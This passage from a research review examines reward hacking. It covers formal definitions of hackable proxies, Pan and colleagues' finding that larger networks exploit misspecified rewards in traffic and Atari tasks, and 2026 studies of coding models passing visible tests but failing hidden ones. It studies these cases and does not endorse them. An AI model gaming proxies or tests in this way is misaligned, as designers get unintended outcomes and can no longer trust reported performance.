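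Mechergui and Sreedharan object that the method looks for one true reward, valid in both the intended environment and the actual one, when such a reward may not exist. Their switch example supports this only for rewards attached to actions. The broader objection is harder to answer, because what a robot can infer about a designer from a reward depends on what the designer expected to happen. If the robot drew its inferences from the designer's model of the environment, in which boxes never fly, the throw would again be unfamiliar and the worst-case rule would lead the robot to avoid it. The robot would need to know that model, which Mechergui and Sreedharan's own algorithm also requires.

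*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also avoids relying on a single reward, by training the policy against a set of plausible proxies that are sufficiently correlated with the true reward.

### How rarely a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward hackable if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward, and unhackable otherwise. They showed that unhackable pairs are rare, so a designer who leaves something out of a reward can seldom assume that the omission is harmless.

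In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot never leaves to chance whether it cleans a room.

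The second proxy also fails once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, with probability 0.5, earns 0.5 from the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. Cleaning the attic with probability 0.4 and the kitchen for certain earns only 0.4 from the proxy but is worth 1.4 to the owner. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards rates all policies equally. The result still holds when the comparison is restricted to policies that come close to the best return.

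If there are only finitely many policies to choose from, though, a useful unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward always exists under a mild condition. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected that condition. It requires that the lists of how often each policy visits each state and takes each action, treated as points, do not all lie on one line. But policies usually choose actions at random during training, and a neural network's weights can be adjusted continuously, so the set of possible policies is usually not finite.

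Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. Their definition counts every disagreement between the proxy and the true reward, even when the proxy undervalues an excellent policy that training would never have found. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward. Under this definition, reward hacking occurs when the best policy under the proxy is worse, by the true reward, than a reference policy.

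This gives a borderline result when applied loosely to the drawer experiment, using the trained policy in place of the best one. Training on Robometer raised successes and wrong-drawer failures by nearly the same amount. If a wrong-drawer failure does slightly less harm than a success does good, training made little overall difference. But the designer would have done better to keep the original policy if the wrong drawer holds something fragile.

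### Whether stronger learners exploit flaws more

If nearly every proxy has a flaw, it matters whether better learners are more likely to find it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the first systematic test of this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated settings: traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and an Atari game. Some gave the right terms the wrong weights, some measured the wrong quantity, and one measured the right quantity in too few places. Pan and colleagues then varied the size of the policy network and, in some settings, the training time, the precision of the actions or the quality of the observations.

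Larger networks often scored higher on the proxy reward but lower on the true one. In one traffic task, the designer wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car onto a highway, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp so that the more numerous cars already on the highway never had to slow down. With five of the nine proxy rewards, the true reward fell as networks grew. In four of those cases it fell suddenly, which would make the drop hard to predict from smaller networks.

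The flaw did no such damage in the other four. One Atari reward function rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more, although some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start.

Later results, mostly from language models, are mixed. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which used small grid worlds, the exploitation persisted when the models were scaled up to 14 billion parameters. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that reward hacking on its coding tasks appeared only above a certain model size. But *SpecBench* (2026) found that stronger coding models had a smaller gap between their scores on visible tests and on hidden tests of the full specification, though even the strongest models still had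 some gap.

These findings are compatible, because "stronger" can mean better at raising the reward or better at working out what somebody wanted. The models in *SpecBench* could read the specification, and nearly all of them passed the visible tests, so they differed in how well they had understood the rest. Most of the robot policies in the earlier cases receive joint angles and positions, with no written instruction to suggest that a package should stay on the floor. For them, a larger network or longer training mainly improves the search for reward, as in the situation Pan and colleagues studied. Robots that follow written instructions might benefit from better understanding, but Li and colleagues' robot also received an instruction and still switched from grasping to pushing.
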